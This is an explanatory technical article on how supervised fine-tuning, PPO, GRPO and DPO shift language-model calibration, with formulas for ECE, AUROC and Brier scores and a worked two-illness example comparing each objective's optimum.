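# How supervised fine-tuning, PPO, GRPO and DPO affect the calibration of language models

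## What calibration means and what the four methods train for

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far, and generates text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are right. Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Calibration matters when people or programs act on a model's answers without checking each one. For example, a clinic can use low confidence to decide which cases to send to a doctor, and a search system can use it to decide when to look up documents, but only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong.

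Developers build a language model in stages. Pre-training teaches it to predict the next token of a very large body of text, and later stages change how it answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) are forms of reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of answers in which a judge preferred one to the other. All four methods change the model's probabilities, so each may change its calibration. If two methods affect calibration differently, the cause may be the algorithm or the scores used in training, and researchers cannot tell which from an experiment that varies both at once.

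The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the model's answer, $Y$ for the right answer and $\hat{P}$ for the model's confidence. Perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be right. A single question usually has one observed outcome, right or wrong, which isn't enough to check a confidence of 0.8. Researchers therefore pool answers of similar confidence, as *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) explains, and compare the pool's average confidence with the share that is right. Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that gets only 30% of its answers right is perfectly calibrated if its confidence in each is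 0.3, but it isn't very useful.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The definition doesn't specify how to obtain the confidence. Suppose a model is asked "Who wrote the 1826 novel *The Last Man*?" and correctly answers Mary Shelley. Researchers have at least four ways to assign a confidence value to that answer, shown below with numbers invented for illustration.

The *answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, and gives "Shelley" 0.90 once "Mary" is in place, the answer probability is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ to a question $x$,

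$$c(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Long answers get small products merely because they are long, so some researchers take the geometric mean over tokens, here $\sqrt{0.54} \approx 0.73$. For tasks with a fixed list of options, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide by the total probability of all the options, so that the confidences sum to one. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) covers only the tokens of the final answer, with the reasoning text as part of what comes before them.

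The answer probability covers only one exact wording. The 0.54 therefore excludes other wordings the model might use, such as "Shelley" or "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley". *Sampled-answer confidence* counts these too. The experimenter asks the model the question 20 times, groups the replies that mean the same thing and takes the largest group's share of the total. If 11 replies are "Mary Shelley", one is "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley", two are "Shelley" and six name somebody else, the confidence is 14/20 = 0.70. Grouping methods vary. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which presents the SimpleQA benchmark of short factual questions, groups replies by matching strings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups them by meaning and leaves open whether other kinds of confidence behave the same way.

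*Self-evaluation confidence* comes from a second question about the first answer. In Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), models first propose an answer and then evaluate the probability that it is correct. Xie and colleagues follow the answer with the prompt "Is this answer correct? Answer only Yes/No." and read the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\hat{c}_s = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

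With 0.72 on "Yes" and 0.08 on "No", this comes to 0.90. The remaining 0.20, which the model spreads over other tokens, drops out.

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase in the text that the model writes. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model is prompted to reply with only the probability that its guess is correct, and a script reads the reply as a number. If the model writes "0.95", that figure is ordinary generated text, and nothing in the network forces it to match the 0.54.

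So one answer has a confidence of 0.54, 0.70, 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the measure. Suppose the model has these same four values on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 of them right. Its sampled-answer confidence (0.70) is calibrated, its answer probability (0.54) is too low, and the other two are too high. A model can be calibrated by one measure and badly off by another, so a claim that a training method harms calibration is incomplete until it names the measure.

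The same measure of confidence can give different values for the same answer, depending on the text that precedes it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Across five open models and four question-answering datasets, they kept each model's answer and its label of right or wrong fixed, and varied only the text before the answer. Confidence averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a stated probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases, so the two readings cannot both be calibrated. The first was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the second was above it in all 20. A comparison of two training methods therefore has to use the same prompt as well as the same measure.

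### ECE, AUROC and the Brier score

The commonest summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Following Guo and colleagues, one sorts $n$ answers by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|,$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of right answers in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. Lower is better. Here is the sum for 100 answers in three bins:

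| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.070 |

The ECE is 0.010 + 0.015 + 0.070 = 0.095. Over the whole set, the average confidence is 0.665 and the accuracy is 0.59. These differ by only 0.075 because slight underconfidence in the lowest bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE adds absolute gaps, so gaps in different bins don't cancel. Some researchers make the bins equally wide, while others put the same number of answers in each. In Kim and Kang's experiments, the choice of estimator changed the comparison between stated and token confidence by only 0.005 to 0.027, far less than the choice of prompt did.

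ECE can mislead comparisons of training methods, because any method that makes an overconfident model more accurate can lower its ECE without making its confidence more informative. Suppose a model's confidence is always 1. All its answers fall into the top bin, so its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy. If training raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%, its ECE halves from 0.20 to 0.10, but its confidence is still 1 on every answer and so can't help identify the wrong ones. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, therefore read ECE together with a histogram of the confidences and a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence. They regard a model as uncalibrated for practical purposes if its confidences all cluster in a narrow range, whatever its ECE.

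A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 on every question has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. It lacks discrimination, which AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A constant confidence gives 0.5, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all leaves it unchanged, while the ECE may change a great deal.

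Two sets of confidence scores can have nearly the same ECE but err in opposite directions. In Kim and Kang's averages, token confidence had a mean ECE of 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt, but the first figure came mostly from underconfidence and the second from overconfidence. The AUROC also differed, at 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. Stated confidence on the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, between those two values. Measures of confidence can also change differently during a conversation. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found that after a single follow-up message from the user, the ECE of one 7-billion-parameter model fell for stated confidence, rose for the likelihood of the answer tokens, and barely changed for self-evaluation.

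The Brier score responds to calibration and discrimination together. It is the mean squared distance between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A right answer given with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 80% accuracy, a model that is always certain scores 0.20, a model that always reports 0.8 scores 0.16, and a model with a confidence of 1 in its right answers and 0 in its wrong ones scores 0. Real models can also have similar ECEs but different Brier scores. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested two ways of computing answer likelihood for Phi-2, a small model, on the science questions of the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Averaging over tokens gave an ECE of 0.134 and a Brier score of 0.269, while summing gave 0.131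 and 0.228. The Brier score still has the same problem as ECE, because for a model that is always certain it equals the error rate and so falls as accuracy rises.

### Proper scoring rules

What the Brier score does have, and ECE lacks, is the property of being a proper scoring rule. A score for probability forecasts is proper if the forecaster gets the best result, on average, by reporting the true probability. The standard example is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If an event has a true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected loss is

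$$-q \log p - (1-q) \log (1-p),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $p = q$. For $q = 0.7$ (with natural logarithms), a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.611 on average. A forecast of 0.5 costs 0.693, one of 0.9 costs 0.765, and one of 0.99 costs 1.389. Exaggeration is expensive because the rare failures are so costly. Compare a score that looks equally sensible, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Its expected value here is $0.7(1-p) + 0.3p = 0.7 - 0.4p$, which is lowest at $p = 1$, so a forecaster who wants a good score should claim certainty about an event that fails to happen 30% of the time.

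Scoring rules matter for training as well as for measurement, since a training loss is itself a score. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that log loss is lowest, in expectation, only when the model recovers the true distribution of the data. This result applies to whichever probability enters the loss, so log loss on the tokens of an answer directly trains the answer probability, but not a confidence figure that the model might later write down. *ConfTuner* (2025) notes that the theory does not directly apply to stated confidence, because the model outputs it as a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%". It therefore computes a Brier score over the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens, so that a model with a two-thirds chance of being right does best by writing 67%.

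### Where the four methods sit in training

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual way to turn a pre-trained model into one that people like to use. SFT on good examples comes first. Human judges then compare pairs of outputs from the fine-tuned model, and their choices are used to train a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, reinforcement learning, commonly with PPO, trains the language model to produce outputs that score higher. DPO replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single training stage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a replacement for PPO and applied it to a model that had already gone through SFT on mathematics.

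A model can go through several of these stages, which complicates experiments. Xie and colleagues note that the Qwen3 models, a widely used open family, were last trained with GRPO. Fine-tuning a released Qwen3 model with SFT therefore tests SFT after reinforcement learning, and the effect may differ from that of SFT on a model that has only been pre-trained.

SFT minimises cross-entropy, which is log loss applied to each token of the example answer. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$ from a dataset $D$,

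$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

SFT uses the same loss as pre-training, but on prompts paired with finished answers instead of ordinary text. The loss doesn't include a score for the answer. People may write the answers, or the model may generate them and a filter then keeps the correct ones. An answer can be a page of worked mathematics or, as in Yaldiz and colleagues' experiments, one token that names the correct option.

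PPO works without example answers. It needs prompts and something that scores outputs, and the model supplies the outputs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. For each sampled token, let

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

be its present probability divided by its probability when the model sampled it. PPO maximises

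$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{PPO}} = \mathbb{E}_t \Bigl[ \min\bigl( \rho_t A_t, \; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t \bigr) \Bigr].$$

The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the output did than the model's expected score at that point. Training raises the token's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The second term applies clipping, which removes the gain from moving the probability beyond a set range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a token had a probability of 0.50 at sampling, there is no further gain from raising it above 0.60 when the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.40 when the advantage is negative. This limit applies to one round of updates, after which the model samples afresh and the ratio starts again from 1.

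The expected score comes from a second network, the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model. It predicts the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far, and is trained to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the actual rewards. In the simplest version, the advantage is $A_t = r - V(x, y_{<t})$, where $r$ is the reward and $V$ is the prediction. If the value model predicts 0.7, a reward of 1 gives an advantage of 0.3 and a reward of 0 gives −0.7. Training on language usually adds a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model after SFT. The penalty subtracts $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, where $\beta$ sets its strength.

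The PPO and GRPO formulas do not specify the reward. It may be the output of a model trained on human preferences, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It can also be a proper scoring rule. For example, Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, have a model predict the probability of an event and use the log-likelihood of the observed outcome as the reward.

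GRPO keeps the clipped ratio and drops the value model. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all and measures each against the rest:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

This number replaces $A_t$ for every token of output $i$. Suppose three outputs in a group of four are right and earn 1, and the fourth earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right output gets an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Dividing by the standard deviation is called group normalisation. GRPO needs the same kind of data as PPO but, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often uses far more samples per prompt, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the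 other outputs in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. The original version of GRPO subtracts a KL penalty directly from the objective, with $\beta = 0.04$ in that paper. Yaldiz and colleagues omit the penalty and describe this as common practice.

DPO needs triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y_w$ and a rejected output $y_l$. It also needs a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the goal that PPO pursues in the preference pipeline, a high reward less a KL penalty, and show that the reward can be rewritten in terms of the model that would be optimal for it: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. They then assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one output to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in their rewards.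 The prompt term cancels in the difference. Let $R_w$ be the preferred output's present probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and $R_l$ the same ratio for the rejected output. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)} \Bigl[ \log \sigma \bigl( \beta \, (\log R_w - \log R_l) \bigr) \Bigr].$$

When training starts from the reference model, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If the preferred output's probability then doubles and the rejected output's halves, the loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls to 0.626. This is log loss again, but it scores a forecast of which of two outputs a judge will prefer. The loss depends on each output's probability only relative to its probability under the reference model.

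*DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of all four methods in a common form, in which each training step changes the log-probabilities of some output tokens in proportion to a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. For PPO it is the advantage, and for GRPO it is the group-based advantage plus a term from the KL penalty. In both cases it can be positive or negative. DPO applies a positive coefficient to the preferred output and an equal negative one to the rejected output, and both shrink in size as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. SFT and DPO train on a dataset fixed in advance, while PPO and GRPO train on text the model has just generated.

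## One uncertain question under each training objective

Training cannot remove all uncertainty, and a small example shows how each of the four objectives affects a model's answers when some remains. The model reads a patient's case notes and answers with a single token, A or B, to name one of two illnesses. Many of the notes list the same symptoms and contain nothing else that distinguishes the illnesses. Of the patients with these notes, 70% have illness A and 30% have illness B. The model's answer probability for A on these notes is $q$, which leaves $1-q$ for B, and training starts at $q = 0.6$.

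The model gives A the higher probability from the start, so its most likely answer is correct 70% of the time, and training can't improve on that. The model is calibrated at $q = 0.7$. At 0.6 it is underconfident by 0.1, and at 1 it would be overconfident by 0.3.

### The optimum of each objective

For SFT, suppose the training set pairs each note with the patient's true illness. The average loss is

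$$\mathcal{L}(q) = -0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$, since log loss is a proper scoring rule. If training overshoots, the notes labelled B pull $q$ back. On the scale of log odds, $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, each gradient step is proportional to $0.7 - q$, so the model approaches 0.7 from either side and stops there.

Xie and colleagues state the general result that minimising cross-entropy also minimises the KL divergence between the data and the model, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions match. They add the condition that the training data must represent the task. If 90% of the training labels were A, SFT would lead to $q = 0.9$, although only 70% of patients have A.

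Now train the same model by PPO or GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Its expected reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

This increases linearly with $q$, so the optimum is $q = 1$. At $q = 0.7$ the average reward is 0.58, because the model still answers B on 30% of the notes and is usually wrong when it does. At $q = 1$ the average reward rises to 0.70, entirely because the model never samples B. The model now gives its most likely answer with certainty, although that answer is no more accurate than before.

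Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even with perfect exploration and a reward that perfectly captures human preferences, the optimum still puts all probability on the best output.

An experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fits this prediction. A small transformer was trained to solve mazes, using a million different training mazes. One version used GRPO, and another used RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which compares each sample's reward with the average reward of the other samples and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. After 9,000 steps of either, the chance that at least one of several attempts would solve a maze was almost the same as for a single attempt. In the medical example, ten sampled answers include the right illness for 99% of notes at $q = 0.7$, but for only 70% at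 $q = 1$, the same as for a single answer. However, the maze experiment measured success, not confidence, and the model may have taken different wrong paths when it failed repeatedly.

A KL penalty of weight $\beta$ holds the model nearer to its starting point. The objective becomes

$$0.3 + 0.4q - \beta \left[ q \log \frac{q}{0.6} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{0.4} \right],$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

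$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.5 \times e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

The 1.5 is the starting odds of A (0.6 to 0.4), and the 0.4 is A's average reward minus B's. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are 82 to 1 and $q$ is 0.99. At $\beta = 1$, $q$ is 0.69. A $\beta$ of about 0.9 gives 0.7, but this is a coincidence, since a different starting point would need a different $\beta$. Even if the model starts out calibrated at $q = 0.7$, training with $\beta = 1$ moves it to 0.78. Only an infinitely strong penalty, which prevents all learning, would keep it at 0.7.

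The same formula holds for any number of possible outputs. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines, the optimal model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that the penalised objective, like SFT, minimises a KL divergence between the model and a target distribution, but with the two swapped. The swap makes no difference in the example, because the model can match either target exactly. The results differ because SFT's target is the frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning's target is the reference model reweighted by reward.

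For DPO, suppose that judges compare A with B on these notes and prefer A in 70% of pairs. DPO's forecast that the judge will prefer A is $\sigma\bigl(\beta \, [\log \frac{q}{1-q} - \log 1.5]\bigr)$. Log loss is lowest when this forecast is 0.7, so

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = 1.5 \times \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are about 7,200 to 1. DPO's predicted probability that the judge prefers A is then perfectly calibrated at 0.7, but the model's probability of answering A is 0.9999. At $\beta = 1$, $q$ is 0.78. If every pair prefers A, there is no finite optimum, because the loss keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1. This could easily happen here, since a judge who knows how common each illness is, but not which one the patient has, would sensibly prefer A every time.

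| Objective | Optimal $q$ | Difference from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the true illnesses | 0.70 | 0 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, no KL penalty | 1 | +0.30 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, $\beta = 1$ | 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.99 | +0.29 |
| DPO, 70% of pairs prefer A, $\beta = 1$ | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| DPO, 70% of pairs prefer A, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.9999 | +0.30 |
| DPO, every pair prefers A | approaches 1 | +0.30 |

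### Advantage weighting and clipping

Xie and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of models trained with PPO and GRPO to advantage weighting. In the example, the expected reward at $q = 0.6$ is 0.54. Answer A earns 0.7 on average, so its average advantage is 0.16, and B's is −0.24. As $q$ rises, so does the expected reward, and A's advantage shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. For a model whose only parameter is the log odds of A, the average gradient is $0.4q(1-q)$, which is positive everywhere between 0 and 1, so $q$ keeps rising on average even after it passes 0.7.

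Subtracting the expected reward makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average. Advantage weighting therefore leads to the maximum of whatever reward the developers choose. This reward is highest at $q = 1$, so the model becomes overconfident.

Clipping limits how far each batch of samples can move the model, but the limits reset with every batch, so clipping delays certainty without preventing it. Take PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and suppose that each batch is very large and that training continues until the clipped objective reaches its maximum for that batch. In the first round, $q$ rises from 0.60 to its upper limit of 0.72. From the second round on, the lower limit takes effect first, so B's probability falls by 20% each round. This brings $q$ to 0.776 after the second round, 0.821 after the third and above 0.99 after the sixteenth. Without clipping, $q$ would reach 1 in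 the first round.

Clipping has almost no effect when the model makes only one small update per batch. Schulman and colleagues note that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order around the policy that sampled the batch.

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result for a version of PPO that stores a separate probability for every action in every situation. Its expected reward converges to the maximum if it is given the true advantages and tries every action infinitely often. For a version with two-layer neural networks, the clipping range changes only a constant factor in the paper's bound on the speed of convergence. An earlier version, *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021), explains that the clipping range determines how many updates take effect, not how large each one is.

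Clipping can still have an effect of its own in some cases. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses small updates with random rewards, which are unrelated to output quality. Even then, the lower clipping limit raises the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and the upper limit reduces it. Clipping could therefore shift the answer probability by itself when two answers earn nearly the same reward, although Bereket and Leskovec found no systematic bias from clipping when models forecast chance events.

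### Group normalisation

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the resulting advantages for right-or-wrong rewards and large groups. If the model is right with probability $p$ on a prompt, a right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

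Each group in the example consists of several answers about one patient. At $q = 0.6$, answer A has an advantage of 0.82 if the patient has A and −0.82 if the patient has B. Its average advantage is $0.7 \times 0.82 - 0.3 \times 0.82 = 0.33$, about twice what it was without normalisation. B's average is −0.49. Normalisation changes the gradient from $0.4q(1-q)$ to $0.4\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is also positive but larger at every $q$ between 0 and 1, with the largest increase proportionally near 0 and 1. The model still ends up answering A every time, but gets there faster.

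That conclusion depends on having no KL penalty. Once there is one, dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward stronger relative to the penalty, and this does move the end point. Mroueh shows that if each round of GRPO fully optimises its penalised objective, without clipping, the success rate follows a recursion with a fixed point. Applied to the example, the recursion is

$$\frac{q_{n+1}}{1-q_{n+1}} = 1.5 \times \exp\left(\frac{0.4}{\beta \sqrt{q_n(1-q_n)}}\right).$$

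At $\beta = 1$, the probability settles at 0.80 with normalisation and 0.69 without it. Normalisation also raises the value of $\beta$ that happens to give 0.7 from about 0.9 to about 2. Even without normalisation, a penalty as weak as *DeepSeekMath*'s 0.04 would allow odds of about 33,000 to 1 in the example.

### Do small advantages grow exponentially?

Xie and colleagues argue that repeated updates give actions with slight advantages "exponentially more probability mass", until the model is almost certain. Whether this is true depends on how the updates work.

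This is true when each step maximises the reward minus a KL penalty measured from the model at the start of that step. Each step then multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$ that is a factor of 1.49, so ten steps raise the odds from 1.5 to 82. The clipped rounds above behave similarly, because each one shrinks B's probability by a fixed fraction.

With plain gradient ascent, however, the updates become very small near certainty because $q(1-q)$ is almost zero there. The table gives the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size) needed to move $q$ from 0.6 to each value, for a model whose only parameter is the log odds of A.

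| $q$ reached | Plain policy gradient | With group normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 266 | 47 |
| 0.999 | 2,528 | 156 |

In the long run, the odds grow in proportion to time with the plain gradient and to the square of time with group normalisation. GRPO is faster partly because its first steps are larger. If a smaller step size made its first step equal to the plain gradient's, GRPO would still reach 0.99 in about 96 units, compared with 266 for the plain gradient. Real training runs usually use an optimiser such as Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients and may undo some of the slowdown.

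The other part of the claim, that even slight advantages eventually lead to near-certainty, holds only without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Suppose A is right for 51% of patients and B for 49%, so their average rewards differ by 0.02. Without the penalty, the optimum is still $q = 1$, though plain gradient ascent takes 20 times as long to get there. With the penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, training raises $q$ only from 0.60 to 0.65.

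### The same reward with a different weighting

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't have to produce certainty. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what several algorithms maximise when rewards are 0 or 1. Let $p$ be the probability of a right answer for a given patient, which is $q$ if the patient has A and $1-q$ if the patient has B. Plain policy gradient maximises the average of $p$. GRPO comes close to maximising the average of $\arcsin \sqrt{p}$. A form of rejection sampling, which draws answers until it has a set number of right ones and then fine-tunes on those, maximises the average of $\log p$. In the example that average is

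$$0.7 \log q + 0.3 \log(1-q).$$

This is the SFT loss with its sign reversed, so its maximum is at $q = 0.7$. The logarithm gives more weight to successes on rarely solved cases. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* gives each case a weight of $1/p$. At $q = 0.7$, patients with B have a weight of 3.3 and patients with A a weight of 1.4. This difference exactly offsets the smaller number of B patients. GRPO's weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the same for $p = 0.7$ and $p = 0.3$, so the update favors the larger group.

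Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these weightings to the plain average. They argue that for a sufficiently flexible model, all of them have the same optimum, with all probability on right answers. That is true if the model can tell the questions apart. When identical notes have different right answers, no model can be right on all of them, and the weighting determines whether the model's probability for the more common answer ends at 0.7 or at 1.

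*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes an algorithm that keeps more terms of a series as the number of samples per prompt grows, and so approaches the logarithmic objective. With three terms the optimum in the example is 0.88, and with sixteen it is 0.70. In a test on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the reward was 1 for naming the right class. Given enough samples, the algorithm's success rates closely followed those of ordinary cross-entropy training. In a separate analysis of language models, GRPO and RLOO drove the success rates on individual prompts towards 0 and 1, while the new algorithm kept them spread out. Neither result measures calibration, but both agree with the calculation.

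The same arithmetic applies to SFT when developers fine-tune a model on its own right answers. Suppose they sample many answers per note at $q = 0.6$ and keep every right one. A then makes up $0.42/0.54$, or 78%, of the data, and each repetition multiplies the odds of A by 7/3, so the model approaches certainty. If they use the same loss but keep exactly one right answer per note, A makes up 70% of the data, and the model stays at 0.7 however often they repeat the procedure.

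### When the model states a probability

Suppose the model writes the probability that the patient has A instead of naming the illness, and its reward is the log-likelihood of the patient's true illness, as in Bereket and Leskovec's work. If it writes $s$, its expected reward is $0.7 \log s + 0.3 \log (1-s)$. This reward is a proper scoring rule, so the best number to write is 70%. The table shows three possible outputs and their advantages for a model that writes each a third of the time.

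| Output | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "60%" | −0.632 | +0.037 |
| "70%" | −0.611 | +0.058 |
| "90%" | −0.765 | −0.095 |

At first, training makes both "60%" and "70%" more likely. As the model writes "90%" less often, the average reward rises, and once it exceeds −0.632, the advantage of "60%" turns negative. Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy always writes "70%". Training still sharpens the distribution over which number to write, so the probability of the text "70%" approaches 1, but the stated confidence is exactly right. The same PPO algorithm can therefore make a model overconfident in one task and calibrated in the other. GRPO is less reliable here because group normalisation can bias the stated probability.

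The differences in reward are small, so a KL penalty matters more. The reward for "70%" is only 0.022 higher than for "60%". At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal model's odds of writing "70%" rather than "60%" are only 1.24 times the reference model's, so it would still write both.

Many models state a confidence with their answer. If the reward checks only the answer, "A, 70% sure" and "A, 99% sure" get the same reward. The reward puts no direct pressure on the model to be more or less calibrated, so any change in the stated confidence must come from elsewhere, such as parameters shared with the answer. Self-evaluation works like the original example, with "Yes" in place of A. Suppose a model always answers A on these notes and then judges whether it was right. With a right-or-wrong reward for the judgement, the best policy is to say "Yes" every time. SFT on true judgements instead leads to a probability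 of 0.7 for "Yes".

### What the example leaves out

In the example, the probability for one kind of note can be adjusted on its own. In a real network, the same parameters affect many questions, so the model may not be able to adjust each probability separately. Suppose it must give the same $q$ to these notes and to an equal number of others on which A is right only 40% of the time. SFT then leads to $q = 0.55$, which is correct on average but 0.15 too low for the first group and 0.15 too high for the second. With a right-or-wrong reward, the average reward is 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, so the optimum is still $q = 1$. On the second group, the model would then assign probability 1 to an answer that is wrong 60% of the time.

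Real notes contain dates, names and turns of phrase that have nothing to do with the illness. Over many passes through the data, a large network can use these details to memorise which patient had which illness. The SFT loss is then lowest when the model puts a probability near 1 on each memorised label, and nothing in the training set keeps $q$ at 0.7 for new patients. SFT therefore reaches its calibrated optimum only if the model learns the frequencies rather than the individual cases, which is one reason to stop training early.

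Reinforcement learning may also stop long before it reaches its optimum. At $q = 0.99$, 92% of GRPO's groups of eight contain only answer A and so provide no learning signal, which slows further progress. The effect on calibration then depends on where training starts. A run that starts at $q = 0.6$ passes through 0.7 on its way to 1, so it improves calibration if it stops near 0.7. If $q$ starts at 0.9, reinforcement learning would only make the model more overconfident, while SFT would bring $q$ back towards 0.7.

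## Pre-trained models and supervised fine-tuning

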